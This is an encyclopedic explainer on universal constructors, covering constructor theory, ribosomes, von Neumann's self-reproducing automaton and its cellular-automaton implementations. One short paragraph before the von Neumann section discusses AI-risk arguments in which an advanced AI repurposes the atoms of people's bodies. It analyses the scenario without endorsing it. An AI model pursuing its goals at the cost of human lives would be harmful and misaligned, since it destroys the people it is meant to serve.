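# Universal constructors, from von Neumann's self-reproducing automata to constructor theory

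## What a universal constructor is

A universal constructor is a machine that could build anything that any machine could build, so long as it had the right instructions. Most machines make only one or a few kinds of thing, and the idea of a universal constructor comes from asking whether a single machine could do the work of all the others, given enough instructions. The mathematician John von Neumann took up the question in the late 1940s, while trying to understand how an organism can produce another as complicated as itself, and he designed a machine that builds machines inside a simplified, imaginary world. The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto have since applied the question to the real world through constructor theory, a proposal to restate the laws of physics as claims about which transformations are possible. Nobody has built a universal constructor or proved that physics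 allows one, though Deutsch conjectures that a proof exists.

### Constructors, descriptions and repertoires

Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, uses "constructor" in a broader sense than usual, for anything that causes a transformation in other physical systems and keeps its ability to cause it again. He calls these systems the constructor's substrates. Automated factories and heat engines are constructors because they end each run ready for the next one. A stick of dynamite is not, because it works only once. Real machines fit the definition only approximately. For example, factory robots make mistakes and wear out without maintenance.

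A catalyst is about the simplest example of a constructor. Iron speeds up the reaction in which hydrogen and nitrogen form ammonia, and is chemically unchanged at the end. Deutsch argues that the iron counts as a cause even though the reaction would happen very slowly without it, because if that ruled it out, nothing would cause anything. Random molecular motion would also assemble a heap of car parts into a car at some tiny rate, far more slowly than the parts would rust, yet we still say that factories cause cars. A catalyst's chemistry fixes what it does, and it has no place to put instructions.

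A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in living cells, does have such a place. Deutsch writes its work as a reaction:

$$\text{amino acids} + \text{ATP} \xrightarrow{\text{RNA + ribosome + enzymes + water}} \text{protein} + \text{AMP} + \text{waste}$$

ATP is the cell's fuel, and AMP is what remains of it after use. Everything written above the arrow is still there afterwards, so all of it belongs to the constructor. The RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, and their order determines which protein is made. Everything else above the arrow is therefore a programmable constructor, meaning one whose product depends on stored instructions, called the description.

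The ribosome reads RNA in a cycle, which *Translation elongation* divides into decoding, bond formation and translocation. It holds three letters of RNA (a codon) in place until a carrier molecule with matching letters brings an amino acid. The ribosome then joins that amino acid to the end of the growing chain, moves along by one codon, and begins again. RNA's four letters can form 64 codons. Three mean "stop", and the other 61 stand for the 20 standard amino acids.

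In *Constructor Theory of Life*, Marletto (2014) describes a programmable constructor $V$ that, with a program $P$ inserted, becomes a constructor $V[P]$ for one particular task. The repertoire of $V$ is the set of all tasks it can be programmed to perform. A ribosome, which is programmed by RNA, has an enormous repertoire, since there are $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, possible chains of just 100 amino acids. The repertoire is also narrow, because a ribosome can only make chains of amino acids.

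A workshop full of robots has a wider range. In Marletto's example, the robots in a car factory contain smaller robots that make handles and windows, and the smaller robots could also make parts for things other than cars. This is possible because a recipe for a car consists of recipes for doors and wheels, which consist of simpler recipes that are less and less specific to cars. The simplest steps, such as leaving an aluminium coating in the air to oxidise, need no instructions. A machine that can carry out the general steps can make anything someone can describe as a sequence of them, which may include other robots and replacements for its own worn parts.

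A description in this sense is a recipe, not just a specimen to copy. Marletto argues that a three-dimensional scanner could not accurately reproduce a bacterium from simple raw materials. Every copying process makes errors, and a scanner working only from the specimen has no standard for identifying them. A recipe that contains knowledge of how the bacterium has to be built supplies that standard.

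A universal constructor is a programmable constructor whose repertoire includes the repertoire of every other possible one. The definition covers only possible constructors, so it does not require a universal constructor to build a perpetual motion machine, which nothing could build. A constructor can be programmable but far from universal, as the ribosome is. For this reason, *Origins of Life* (2017) treats programmable construction as the looser and more general idea.

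### The universal computer as a model

The universal constructor is modelled on a result in the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares. In the version von Neumann presented in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, each square holds a 0 or a 1. At each step the machine reads one square. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way the tape moves and which state comes next. A table of $2n$ entries therefore completely describes a machine with $n$ states.

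Since the table is finite, one can write it on a tape. Turing showed that one fixed machine can do whatever any other machine would do, given that machine's table on its tape. This universal machine can match machines twice its own size and complexity, which von Neumann remarked looks impossible at first. It can do so because the tape carries the extra complexity. The universal machine only needs to be able to look up entries and act on them, which von Neumann compared to using a dictionary and a grammar.

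A universal constructor works the same way but has a different output. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) writes it as $(A, d_X) \to X$, meaning that the constructor $A$, given the description $d_X$ of a machine $X$, produces $X$. Turing's machines produce only marks on a tape, but von Neumann wanted "an automaton whose output is other automata".

A computer can simulate a bridge, but the simulation cannot carry traffic. Deutsch generalises this distinction by classifying processes according to whether their inputs and outputs are information or physical objects. Calculating how far a bridge sags under a lorry turns information into information, so it is a computation, the only kind of process over which a universal computer is universal. Surveying a finished bridge turns an object into information, which is measurement. Building a bridge to a specification turns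 information into an object, which Deutsch calls preparation. Making girders from ore turns one physical object into another.

Deutsch thinks the theory of computation does not contain all of physics, even though a suitable program can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes. The theory does not specify which program corresponds to which physical system, so physics is needed to find out.

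A programmable constructor could have one advantage over a universal computer. A universal computer imitates another computer step by step, and each run may take many more steps and much more memory than the original. A programmable constructor can first build the specialised machine and then pass all later inputs to it, so it has this overhead only once, however often the task recurs.

Constructors also differ from computers in how much supplies matter. Turing's definition assumes unlimited tape and time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out. That does little harm when the question is which calculations are possible in principle, but supplies are a large part of the problem of building a universal constructor. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) therefore require that the user provide only a program. The machine must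 find its own power and raw materials and maintain itself. They conclude that it must be a macroscopic device, and that universality for constructors is radically different from universality for computers.

Universal constructors also differ from Turing's universal machine in what people can prove about them. Turing had defined exactly which machines his had to match. A universal constructor has to match every possible constructor, but the laws of physics determine which constructors are possible, and we don't know all of those laws.

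### Three questions about any claim of universality

Authors have used "universal constructor" for machines with very different abilities, and many mean something much narrower than the definition above. The meaning of a particular claim depends on which products it covers, what inputs the machine makes them from, and what outside parts, power or control it needs.

A universal constructor is usually universal only over some class of products. Von Neumann's class was the automata that can be assembled from a fixed list of elementary parts, and the constructor in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* covers the machines that its own environment can hold. Similarly, one could call a ribosome nearly universal over chains of the 20 standard amino acids, although it cannot make products outside that class, such as bolts.

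A constructor that assembles ready-made parts does much less than one that starts from raw materials. Von Neumann placed his constructor in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of ready-made part float in large numbers, so it never has to make a part. The ribosome likewise receives amino acids already attached to their carriers, and biologists have expanded the range of proteins it can make by changing its inputs. Lee, Yun and Choi (2025), in *Expanding the genetic code*, describe an early case in which researchers altered a carrier to recognise one of the stop codons, and got *E. coli* to put an unnatural amino acid at that position. Other researchers rewrote the whole *E. coli* genome to do without three of the 64 codons, freeing them for new uses. According to *β-Amino Acids Reduce Ternary Complex Stability and Alter the Translation Elongation Mechanism*, more than 200 unnatural amino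 acids with the ordinary type of backbone can now go into proteins.

New inputs alone can extend what a ribosome can make only so far. *EF-P inhibits ribosomal α-hydroxy acid incorporation* reports that building blocks with a different backbone are generally incorporated far less efficiently. Engineers have therefore changed the ribosome itself. One redesign, P7A7, incorporated a backbone-altered amino acid three times as efficiently as its predecessor, but Lee and colleagues note that parts of its core were disordered and that its two halves came together poorly.

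Deutsch argues that a machine is not a constructor if it runs on an internal battery that eventually goes flat. Suppose the battery is flat after run $N$. The machine can then no longer perform its task, so it isn't a constructor. But a constructor must still be one after its next run, so the machine wasn't a constructor after run $N-1$ either, and repeating this step shows that it never was. Without its battery, the same machine may be a constructor for a task whose inputs include a charged battery, with its power then supplied from outside.

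A ribosome depends on such supplies throughout. Separate enzymes attach each amino acid to the right carrier, so the ribosome's accuracy depends partly on them, and many of these enzymes check for errors. *Translational Fidelity during Bacterial Stresses and Host Interactions* puts the resulting error rate at about one wrong amino acid in 10,000. At that rate, about 97% of chains of 300 amino acids would have no errors. The paper also gives an estimate that protein synthesis uses 70% of a cell's ATP. Where several copies of the amino acid proline occur in a row, the ribosome stalls unless a protein called EF-P speeds up the joining.

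When a system copies itself, outside control is the easiest kind of help to overlook. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that when a computer program copies itself, most of the work happens in the interpreter or virtual machine that runs it, even though the program seems to do its own constructing. The interpreter or virtual machine allocates the memory, decodes the instructions and controls what runs when. The paper's examples include Tierra, a virtual computer in which Thomas Ray let self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory.

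A recent construction shows how much the answers can differ for a single machine. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) uses networks of simple units, each of which adds and subtracts its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. One large network, whose connections never change, holds smaller networks in its memory as lists of records and runs them one record at a time. One of the smaller networks is a constructor of 143 records. It reads a network's description from a tape, builds that network in the next section of memory, copies the description onto the next tape and hands control to the new network. When the tape holds its own description, the constructor builds a copy of itself.

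Norton's constructor can build every network whose description fits on its tape, which he has proved with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It is universal for that class of networks but can't build anything outside the memory of one larger network, where its products exist as patterns of bits. The larger network, which plays the role that the laws of physics play for us, also helps the constructor considerably by moving the reading and writing positions, clearing memory on request and carrying out every step. Norton also describes a small general-purpose computer that runs a program of 27 instructions and outputs a complete specification of itself as a string of bytes. Something outside the network has to turn those bytes back into a running machine, but a stored version of the same computer reproduces without that step.

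In some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, an AI would use the atoms in people's bodies for something else. Taken literally, this may require a machine close to a universal constructor, one that can turn bodies, soil or seawater into whatever the AI wants. It may also require much less, depending on what the AI wants to make and what other matter it can reach.

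## Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds machines

Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. A machine tool, by contrast, is generally more complicated than the things people make with it. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), von Neumann gave a reason to expect the same of any machine that builds other machines. The builder must contain a complete description of the machine it builds, along with the equipment to interpret that description and carry it out. By this argument, the builder should always be the more complicated of the two, and if each machine in a line built the next, each would be simpler than the one before.

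Von Neumann returned to the puzzle in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He remarked that each of the two views seems obvious as soon as one adopts it, although each is the negation of the other. He also tried to define "complication" by the difficulty and intricacy of what an object can do, more than by the intricacy of the object itself. He admitted that this was vague, and for many purposes he used the crudest available measure, the number of parts.

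Von Neumann doubted that biology could settle the matter, because nobody understood organisms well enough. He instead studied machines that he could specify completely, and asked whether any of them could build its equal.

### A machine afloat among parts

Von Neumann first listed the elementary parts from which all the machines would be built, defining each part only by how it responds to outside stimuli. Parts as large as whole organisms would already do what the theory is supposed to explain, while starting from single atoms would mean solving problems in chemistry before reaching the question of how parts work together. He therefore chose parts about as complicated as a switch or a girder and imagined an almost unlimited number of them floating in a container. The constructor floats among them, catching parts that happen to touch it and joining them together.

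His accounts differ on how many kinds of part he needed, from eight to about fifteen. The most detailed list comes from three lectures he gave to a small group of friends in June 1948, which Burks reconstructed from the audience's notes and memories. It has eight kinds:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Stimulus organ | Sends a signal if either of its inputs receives one |
| Coincidence organ | Sends a signal only if both inputs receive one |
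| Inhibitory organ | Sends a signal if its first input receives one and its second doesn't |
| Stimuli producer | Supplies signals |
| Rigid member | Acts as a girder and carries no signals |
| Fusing organ | Welds two parts together when a signal reaches it |
| Cutting organ | Undoes a weld when a signal reaches it |
| Muscle | Shrinks to zero length while it receives a signal |

The first four handle information and the others handle matter. Burks suggests how they could join two girders. One muscle connects the ends that have to meet, and a second connects one of those ends to the tip of a fusing organ. When both muscles contract, all three points come together, and a signal makes the fusing organ weld the girders. The muscles return to their full length when their signals stop.

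The constructor also has to identify the parts it catches. Two stimulus organs stick out from it, and when a floating part touches them, the constructor can test it. A stimulus organ passes a signal along, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts.

Girders also serve as memory. A long chain of them works like Turing's tape. A girder attached to the side at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. The machine writes by attaching side girders and erases by removing them.

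Von Neumann only sketched much of this design. Burks found only a few remarks on how the machine would recognise parts, and no account of how muscles would be attached and detached. He suspected that von Neumann had not made up his mind about the list of parts.

### Constructor, copier and controller

The machine has three components, which the Illinois lectures call $A$, $B$ and $C$. Let $X$ be any machine made from the listed parts, and let $\phi(X)$ be a chain of girders that describes it. Von Neumann advised that the description list the consecutive steps for building $X$ rather than give a plan of how its pieces fit together.

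The constructor $A$ reads $\phi(X)$ and builds $X$ out of floating parts, consuming the chain as it goes:

$$A + \phi(X) \to A + X$$

The copier $B$ takes any description, consumes it, and produces two copies:

$$B + \phi(X) \to B + \phi(X) + \phi(X)$$

Neither ability breaks the rule that machines can build only things simpler than themselves. $A$ can build something larger than itself, but only when given a description as complex as the product. $B$ turns one chain into two, but two copies are no more complex than one.

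The controller $C$ does nothing except switch the other two on and off, tie things together and cut them loose. It first has $B$ make two copies of $\phi(X)$. It then has $A$ build $X$ from one of them, which uses that copy up. Finally it ties the other copy to $X$ and releases the pair:

$$(A+B+C) + \phi(X) \to (A+B+C) + \big[X + \phi(X)\big]$$

This holds for every $X$ made from the listed parts, including the machine $A+B+C$. With that machine's own description on the chain, the result is

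$$(A+B+C) + \phi(A+B+C) \to (A+B+C) + \big[(A+B+C) + \phi(A+B+C)\big]$$

The machine has copied both itself and its description, so the offspring can do the same. None of the three components can reproduce alone. In this version the parent gives its only remaining description to the offspring and cannot reproduce again. Burks points out that this is easy to fix by having $B$ make three copies, so that the parent keeps one.

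The 1948 lecture gives the same scheme in a different order. $A$ builds first, then $B$ copies the description and inserts the copy into the new machine. The lecture also uses $D$ differently, as Xie (2026) explains in *Dalek*, a paper that adapts the scheme to software agents. In 1948 $D$ stood for the whole of $A+B+C$, but here, as in the Illinois lectures, it stands for something extra that the machine builds. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, see no logical need for two sets of identical instructions, because a machine can read a single chain and copy it afterwards, as in the 1948 order.

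Von Neumann argued that giving a machine a description of itself isn't circular, because he had defined $A$, $B$ and $C$ for any $X$ before considering the case in which $X$ is the machine itself. Someone can build $A+B+C$, write its description, and then attach that description without changing the machine it describes.

### One description with two uses

The offspring needs its own description to reproduce. If the parent's description covered this too, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

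Counting cells leads to the same conclusion. In von Neumann's later grid version of the design, describing a machine that fits in a rectangle of $n$ cells takes at least $2n+12$ cells. The rectangle cannot also hold the description, because $2n+12$ is always larger than $n$.

The design avoids this because $\phi(A+B+C)$ describes the machine without its chain. $A$ interprets the description as instructions and builds the offspring's body. $B$ copies the description link by link, without interpreting it, to make the offspring's chain. A copier of fixed size can handle a chain of any length because it repeats the same few operations at each link. Von Neumann identified this copying step as the one that gets around the rule that a builder must exceed its product.

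Von Neumann had his machine copy a separate description, rather than copy itself by inspection, on grounds of convenience. In 1949 he considered and rejected a tool in a machine shop that would search over any object, list its parts and connections, and build another from the list. Such a tool could be applied to itself. But it would have to make a description anyway before building the copy, and the parts of a machine connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already listed. A description in the form of a chain is easier to copy because it runs in only one direction.

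In the manuscript that forms the second half of the book, written in 1952 and 1953, von Neumann gave a more basic reason for copying a description instead of the machine itself. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to stimulate it and watch the response. In a working machine, the stimulus may spread and change other parts while the copier is still examining the machine. A description is "quasi-quiescent", meaning that it stays unchanged while the copier explores it. Marletto's objection to the bacterium scanner concerned copying errors instead.

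Von Neumann also thought it "very likely", though he did not prove it, that any machine able to work out its own description by examining itself would run into a logical paradox of the kind Jules Richard had found. One such paradox starts with a list of all the expressions in some language that define a yes-or-no function of whole numbers. The expression "the opposite of whatever the $n$th function on the list gives for $n$" also defines a yes-or-no function, so it should be on the list, but its function differs from every function there. Von Neumann's scheme shows that self-inspection is unnecessary, since a machine can carry a finished description of itself.

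### Payloads and accidents

The machine can also build something that plays no part in reproduction. Call this payload $D$, and put the description of $A+B+C+D$ on the chain:

$$(A+B+C) + \phi(A+B+C+D) \to (A+B+C) + \big[(A+B+C+D) + \phi(A+B+C+D)\big]$$

$D$ can be any machine that the constructor can build. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, the idea that such machines could serve as general-purpose manufacturers first appears in von Neumann's work.

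Random changes matter most in the description. If one element of $A$, $B$ or $C$ changes, the machine will usually fail to reproduce, for instance because $C$ may no longer start the others at the right moment. If the change is in the chain, the machine still works but builds something different. A change in the section that describes $A$, $B$ or $C$ will typically produce sterile offspring. A change in the section that describes $D$ produces offspring that reproduce normally, carry a modified payload $D'$ and pass it on.

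A change in the parent's payload itself, however, does not affect later generations, because $A$ builds the offspring from the description without using the parent's body as a model.

Von Neumann used inheritable change to distinguish real self-reproduction from cases such as a growing crystal, which makes more of its own pattern but which nobody would count as self-reproducing. He also considered letting machines rewrite their own descriptions in response to experience, so that their offspring would inherit the changes. He saw no difficulty in building this in, but thought it needed much more analysis before it was relevant to evolution.

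### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that the degenerative rule, by which a machine builds only machines simpler than itself, holds only below some minimum number of parts. Above that number, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more complex, and construction can become "explosive". He put the minimum in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but said that he had no good estimate.

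The design shows why there might be a complexity threshold. A machine cannot reproduce until it has a complete constructor, copier and controller. Once it has them, these parts need not grow to build more complex products, because all further complexity can go into the description.

A finished design for $A+B+C$ would prove that machines of that size can reproduce, but not that smaller machines can't, so it is weaker evidence for the threshold itself. Von Neumann also pointed out that the threshold number depends on how one defines the parts, and larger, more capable parts would lower it.

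*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, describes von Neumann's aim as finding the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. According to the notes, he knew that his scheme was not the simplest way to achieve self-replication alone. If so, the threshold applies to machines that can pass on variations, and a simple pattern that copies itself is not a counterexample.

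In the payload case, the offspring has more parts than its parent, because the parent had no $D$ in its body. Later generations are identical to that offspring, so complexity increases only once. Any further increase requires a change in the description that adds something useful to $D$. The scheme allows such changes, but nothing in it makes them likely. Xie notes that actual growth of complexity remained an open problem in the later literature.

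### The likeness to the cell

Von Neumann himself saw the resemblance to heredity. In the 1948 lecture he said that the description functions roughly as a gene, and that the copier duplicates the genetic material, which is the fundamental operation in the multiplication of living cells. The payload reminded him of the enzymes that genes cause cells to make.

Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA five years later, and biologists then found that cells divide the labour in much the same way. One set of enzymes copies the DNA regardless of what it codes for. Separate machinery, which includes the ribosome, interprets the same DNA to make proteins, including the enzymes that do the copying. The biologist Sydney Brenner explained the scheme in a Web of Stories interview segment titled "Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right". The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had written in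 1944 that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder, whereas in von Neumann's scheme a separate constructor has to read the plan.

Von Neumann identified one limit to the likeness. He thought that a natural gene probably contains only general cues, because it acts inside an organism that already exists and can supply the rest. He added that this explanation must be incomplete, since evolution started from simple entities in lifeless surroundings.

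The match also doesn't show that this is the only good arrangement, or why it is a good one. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, call the design "strikingly prescient" about DNA, but think that significant questions remain about its specific benefits. Marletto and colleagues go much further, claiming that under laws of physics not tailored to life, every accurate self-reproducer must contain a copyable set of instructions and a programmable constructor to carry them out.

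### What the machine is given

Von Neumann said that describing any machine made from the listed parts, and designing an $A$ to build it, would take a lot of work but pose no great difficulty, and he compared the argument to Turing's. But he did not carry out the work for floating parts, so even for this limited class, the case for universality is only a convincing outline. The constructor cannot make anything that requires a new kind of part or a change inside an existing one. For example, it could not make a girder out of ore, and it could repair a cracked girder only by replacing it.

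Von Neumann assumed a free supply of finished parts without asking where they came from. He acknowledged that this left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. He meant the questions of why the molecules in living things are the kinds they are, and why the working parts of organisms are so much larger than atoms.

The design also assumes that energy is available. Von Neumann set fuel aside for the first design and thought of adding a battery to the list of parts later. The model includes movement and contact but ignores forces, which is why Burks named it "kinematic". The machine falls well short of the standard that Marletto and colleagues set, under which the user provides only a program.

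Once someone has supplied a description, the machine needs no outside operator to direct the work, because its control unit $C$ is one of its own components and the constructor builds it into every offspring. In that respect, the machine is more self-sufficient than a computer program that needs an interpreter to copy itself.

### Why he moved to a grid

Even without forces or fuel, the floating machine was hard to analyse, because any proof would have to follow girders as they moved, turned and came into contact. Von Neumann suspected that the machine needed more than two dimensions, but Burks later argued that two are probably enough. McMullin remarks in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that the kinematic approach wasn't tractable in the 1940s and 1950s.

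During a discussion of the floating model, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested dividing space into cells instead, which would make the problem easier to treat mathematically. Von Neumann agreed that a first investigation should concentrate on logic and avoid even geometry as far as possible. He would then put back the physical complications one at a time, first geometry and motion, then mechanics, physics and chemistry, and finally the structures found in living bodies. In the manuscript he began in 1952, nothing moves, and space is an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. A machine is a pattern of these states.

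Von Neumann acknowledged that moving an object, which is simple in nature, is about as complicated in the grid as reproducing it, so every machine stays where its parent built it. The grid also avoids the problem of supplies. The constructor doesn't have to catch parts, because it builds by switching quiet cells into other states, and there are always more quiet cells.

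## Working constructors in cellular automata

Von Neumann's grid is a cellular automaton, meaning that all its cells change state together in steps by the same local rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and the states of its four adjacent cells. Because the cells don't move, the rule has to provide wires, logic, and a way for a signal to turn an empty cell into a working part.

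### The 29 states

One of the 29 states is empty, and a cell in that state stays empty until a signal reaches it. Sixteen states are wires, which von Neumann called transmission states. A wire points in one of four directions, is ordinary or special, and either carries a signal or doesn't. Another four are confluent states, which join wires, and the last eight occur only while a cell is under construction.

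A signal travels one cell per step in the direction its wire points. If several wires of the same kind point at a wire cell, a signal from any of them sets it off, so the cell works as an OR gate. A confluent cell works as an AND gate, responding only if every ordinary wire pointing at it carries a signal. It takes one step longer than a wire to pass the signal on. It passes the signal to all adjacent wires that don't point at it, including special ones, which is how a signal gets from an ordinary line to a special one.

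An ordinary wire that carries a signal erases any special wire it points at, and a special wire likewise erases ordinary wires and confluent cells, so a machine can take apart what it has built.

Construction starts when a signal reaches an empty cell. Over the next three or four steps, the presence or absence of a signal at each step selects what the cell becomes. With 1 for a signal and 0 for none, the codes for the wires are:

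| Direction | Ordinary wire | Special wire |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10000 | 1011 |
| Up | 10001 | 1100 |
| Left | 1001 | 1101 |
| Down | 1010 | 1110 |

The code 1111 makes a confluent cell. A single signal followed by silence makes an ordinary wire cell pointing right, so an ordinary wire running to the right grows by one cell whenever a lone signal leaves its end.

Von Neumann also used these codes to read the tape, on which an empty cell stands for 0 and an ordinary wire pointing down stands for 1. The machine sends 10101 into a tape cell. If the cell is a wire, the whole sequence comes out the other side. If the cell is empty, the first four digits turn it into a wire and only the last 1 comes out. Reading a 0 therefore turns it into a 1, and the machine must then empty the cell to restore it.

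### Placing one cell

The construction arm consists of two parallel lines, one ordinary and one special. Suppose the ordinary line is on top and both run right. The arm grows by one column when a single 1 runs off the end of the ordinary line and the code 1011 runs off the end of the special line. The last cell of the special line gets 1100 instead, which makes it point up at the ordinary line.

Suppose the arm ends in column 2 and has to put a confluent cell in column 3 of the upper row. The table shows, step by step, one sequence of signals that does this under von Neumann's rule and then withdraws the arm by one column. Single arrows are ordinary wires, double arrows are special wires, C is the confluent cell and dots are empty cells.

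| Step | Line used | Signal | Upper row, columns 1–3 | Lower row, columns 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | → → · | ⇒ ⇑ · |
| 1 | Ordinary | 1111 | → → C | ⇒ ⇑ · |
| 2 | Special | 1 | → · C | ⇒ ⇑ · |
| 3 | Ordinary | 1010 | → ↓ C | ⇒ ⇑ · |
| 4 | Ordinary | 11001 | → ↓ C | ⇒ ← · |
| 5 | Ordinary | 11100 | → ↓ C | ⇑ ← · |
| 6 | Special | 11011 | ⇒ ↓ C | ⇑ ← · |
| 7 | Special | 11110 | ⇒ ⇓ C | ⇑ ← · |
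| 8 | Special | 1 | ⇒ ⇓ C | ⇑ · · |
| 9 | Ordinary | 110000 | → ⇓ C | ⇑ · · |
| 10 | Ordinary | 1 | → · C | ⇑ · · |

Step 1 places the cell, and the other nine steps withdraw the arm. In a signal of five or six digits, the first 1 empties a cell and the remaining digits encode its replacement. The withdrawal is long because each line can remove only wires of the other kind. The special line first removes the end of the ordinary line. The ordinary line then builds a detour down and back to the left, and uses it to replace the special wire in column 1. After that, the special line removes the detour, and the ordinary line rebuilds its own end.

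The arm ends in its starting shape but one column shorter, so repeating steps 2 to 10 withdraws it further. Placing the cell takes 4 steps of signalling and withdrawing one column takes 33, not counting the time signals take to travel along the arm.

The arm can also fill two rows of cells as it withdraws, starting from the far end. If another code follows the single 1 in step 8 or step 10, the cell that has just become empty turns into a chosen part.

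Every code produces a cell that carries no signal, so the constructor has to send a starting signal into the finished machine. On von Neumann's grid, a constructor is "universal" if it can build any finite pattern of these resting cells. There are other patterns that no constructor can build.

### From paper to running machines

Burks completed von Neumann's design for publication in 1966 but did not specify every cell. Two years later, the British computer scientist Edgar Codd showed on paper that eight states were enough for universal construction and self-reproduction. In Codd's rule, a train of eight cells makes the arm extend, and a train of 24 makes it mark a cell.

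Tim Hutton produced the first complete version of Codd's machine in 2009. He found mistakes in the design that would have stopped it from working and corrected them with small changes to the machine and the rule. His version has about 283 million cells, and he estimated that it would need at least $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ steps to copy itself, far too many to watch.

John Devore altered Codd's rule in 1973, kept the eight states, and designed a self-reproducing machine of only 94,794 cells, so the small number of states is not the main reason Codd's machine is so large. A simulation in 1992 showed the last stages of Devore's machine copying itself, and one in the 2000s ran the whole process. Edwin Roger Banks had already shown in his 1971 thesis that four states are enough for universal construction, though he did not build a self-reproducing machine.

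Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first fully implemented machine of von Neumann's type in 1995. They added three cell states to his 29 so that signals could cross and cells could store information. The machine needs about 63 billion steps to copy itself, which would take two years at a thousand steps per second. Nobili and Pesavento had not seen it do so when they published it. In 2008 Golly, a program for running cellular automata, began running these rules with a method that stores how blocks of cells develop and reuses the results. The machine can now copy itself in a few minutes on a desktop computer.

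| Machine | States | Cells in machine | Cells in tape | Steps per copy | How far it has been shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codd, 1968; Hutton, 2009 | 8 | 283 million with tape | 208 million | At least $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ (estimate) | Designed on paper, later built in full, too slow to run to a copy |
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | $6.34 \times 10^{10}$ | Run |
| Nobili, 2007 | 32 | 5,313 | 56,325 | $9.59 \times 10^{9}$ | Run |
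| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | $2.61 \times 10^{11}$ | Run |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | $1.8 \times 10^{8}$ | Run |

William Buckley's 2008 machine uses von Neumann's original 29-state rule. Buckley claims that a machine can reproduce in that rule without crossing signals.

Most of the later improvement came from shorter tapes. The 1995 tape has 23 times as many cells as its machine, and the 2012 tape has 2.25 times as many. Nobili's 2007 version, for example, shortens its tape with run-length encoding, which stores a repeated instruction once with a count.

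The 1995 machine also does not return to its original state after copying itself, so it can't make a second copy, a defect that affects evolution. The machines in the table from 2007 onwards can make a second copy.

Running a constructor tests one description, usually its own. The claim that the constructor is universal covers every description, so it rests on an argument that the codes supply every part and that the arm can reach every place. A run also covers only finitely many generations. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* points out that descendants on a flat grid can collide, so a designer would have to prove unlimited reproduction separately.

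### Constructors in the Game of Life

Von Neumann and Codd designed their rules to make construction possible. John Conway's Game of Life has only two states, live and dead, and its rules include nothing like a wire or an arm. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. In *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982), Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy sketched a proof that a universal constructor is possible in Life.

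Constructors in Conway's Game of Life build with gliders, patterns of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. Colliding gliders can leave stable objects behind. In later designs, a construction arm is a stream of gliders aimed at a small stationary object. Depending on their timing, the gliders push the object away, pull it back, or make it release another glider sideways towards the building site.

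Andrew Wade's Gemini, from 2010, was the first pattern in Life to construct itself. It has two identical ends with construction arms, and a tape of gliders travels back and forth between them. The arms build new ends a short distance away and dismantle the old ones. After 33,699,586 steps, the whole pattern has moved 5,120 cells along one axis and 1,024 along the other. Gemini has been run in full. It leaves no extra copy behind, so it is a spaceship, the Life term for a pattern that travels. It reuses its one tape, so it needs no copier.

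Dave Greene built a pattern in November 2013 that copies both its tape and its machinery, and it has run on a computer. Each copy makes one child, which then blocks its parent from making another, so the copies form a line. By some definitions, this growth is too limited for the pattern to count as a true replicator.

A constructor that builds by colliding gliders is universal only over the patterns that glider collisions can make. That class is harder to describe than von Neumann's because no short table of codes lists which collisions produce which objects.

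### Copying without constructing

Self-reproduction and universal construction often appear together, but neither requires the other. Nobili and Pesavento published a constructor for von Neumann's original 29-state cellular automaton that can build other machines but doesn't reproduce, because it can't copy its tape or start its offspring.

In 1984 Christopher Langton changed Codd's rule, giving up universal construction and computation, and obtained a self-reproducing pattern of 86 cells. The pattern is a square loop with an arm and signals circulating inside it. Most of the signals make the arm grow, and two make it turn left. Where the arm leaves the loop, each signal splits into two copies, one staying in the loop and the other travelling down the arm. Because the four sides of a square are identical, the same short list of instructions works for each side. After the arm has turned enough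 times to run into itself, it closes into a new loop with the signals already inside, and the two loops separate.

Like von Neumann's machine, Langton's loop both follows and copies its instructions. But it can build only another loop. It cannot accept the description of a different machine, and building anything else would require changing the rules.

In other cases, the rule does the copying without any help from the pattern. Consider a rule that makes each cell the sum of its four neighbours, counting modulo 2. Write one step as $F = N + S + E + W$, where each letter shifts the whole pattern by one cell in a compass direction. Taking two steps gives

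$$F^2 = (N+S+E+W)^2 = N^2 + S^2 + E^2 + W^2,$$

because every mixed term, such as $NE$, appears twice and cancels. Repeating this shows that after $2^k$ steps, the grid holds the sum of four copies of the starting pattern, each shifted by $2^k$ cells. If $2^k$ is larger than the pattern, the copies don't overlap. Any pattern at all reproduces under this rule, including random noise.

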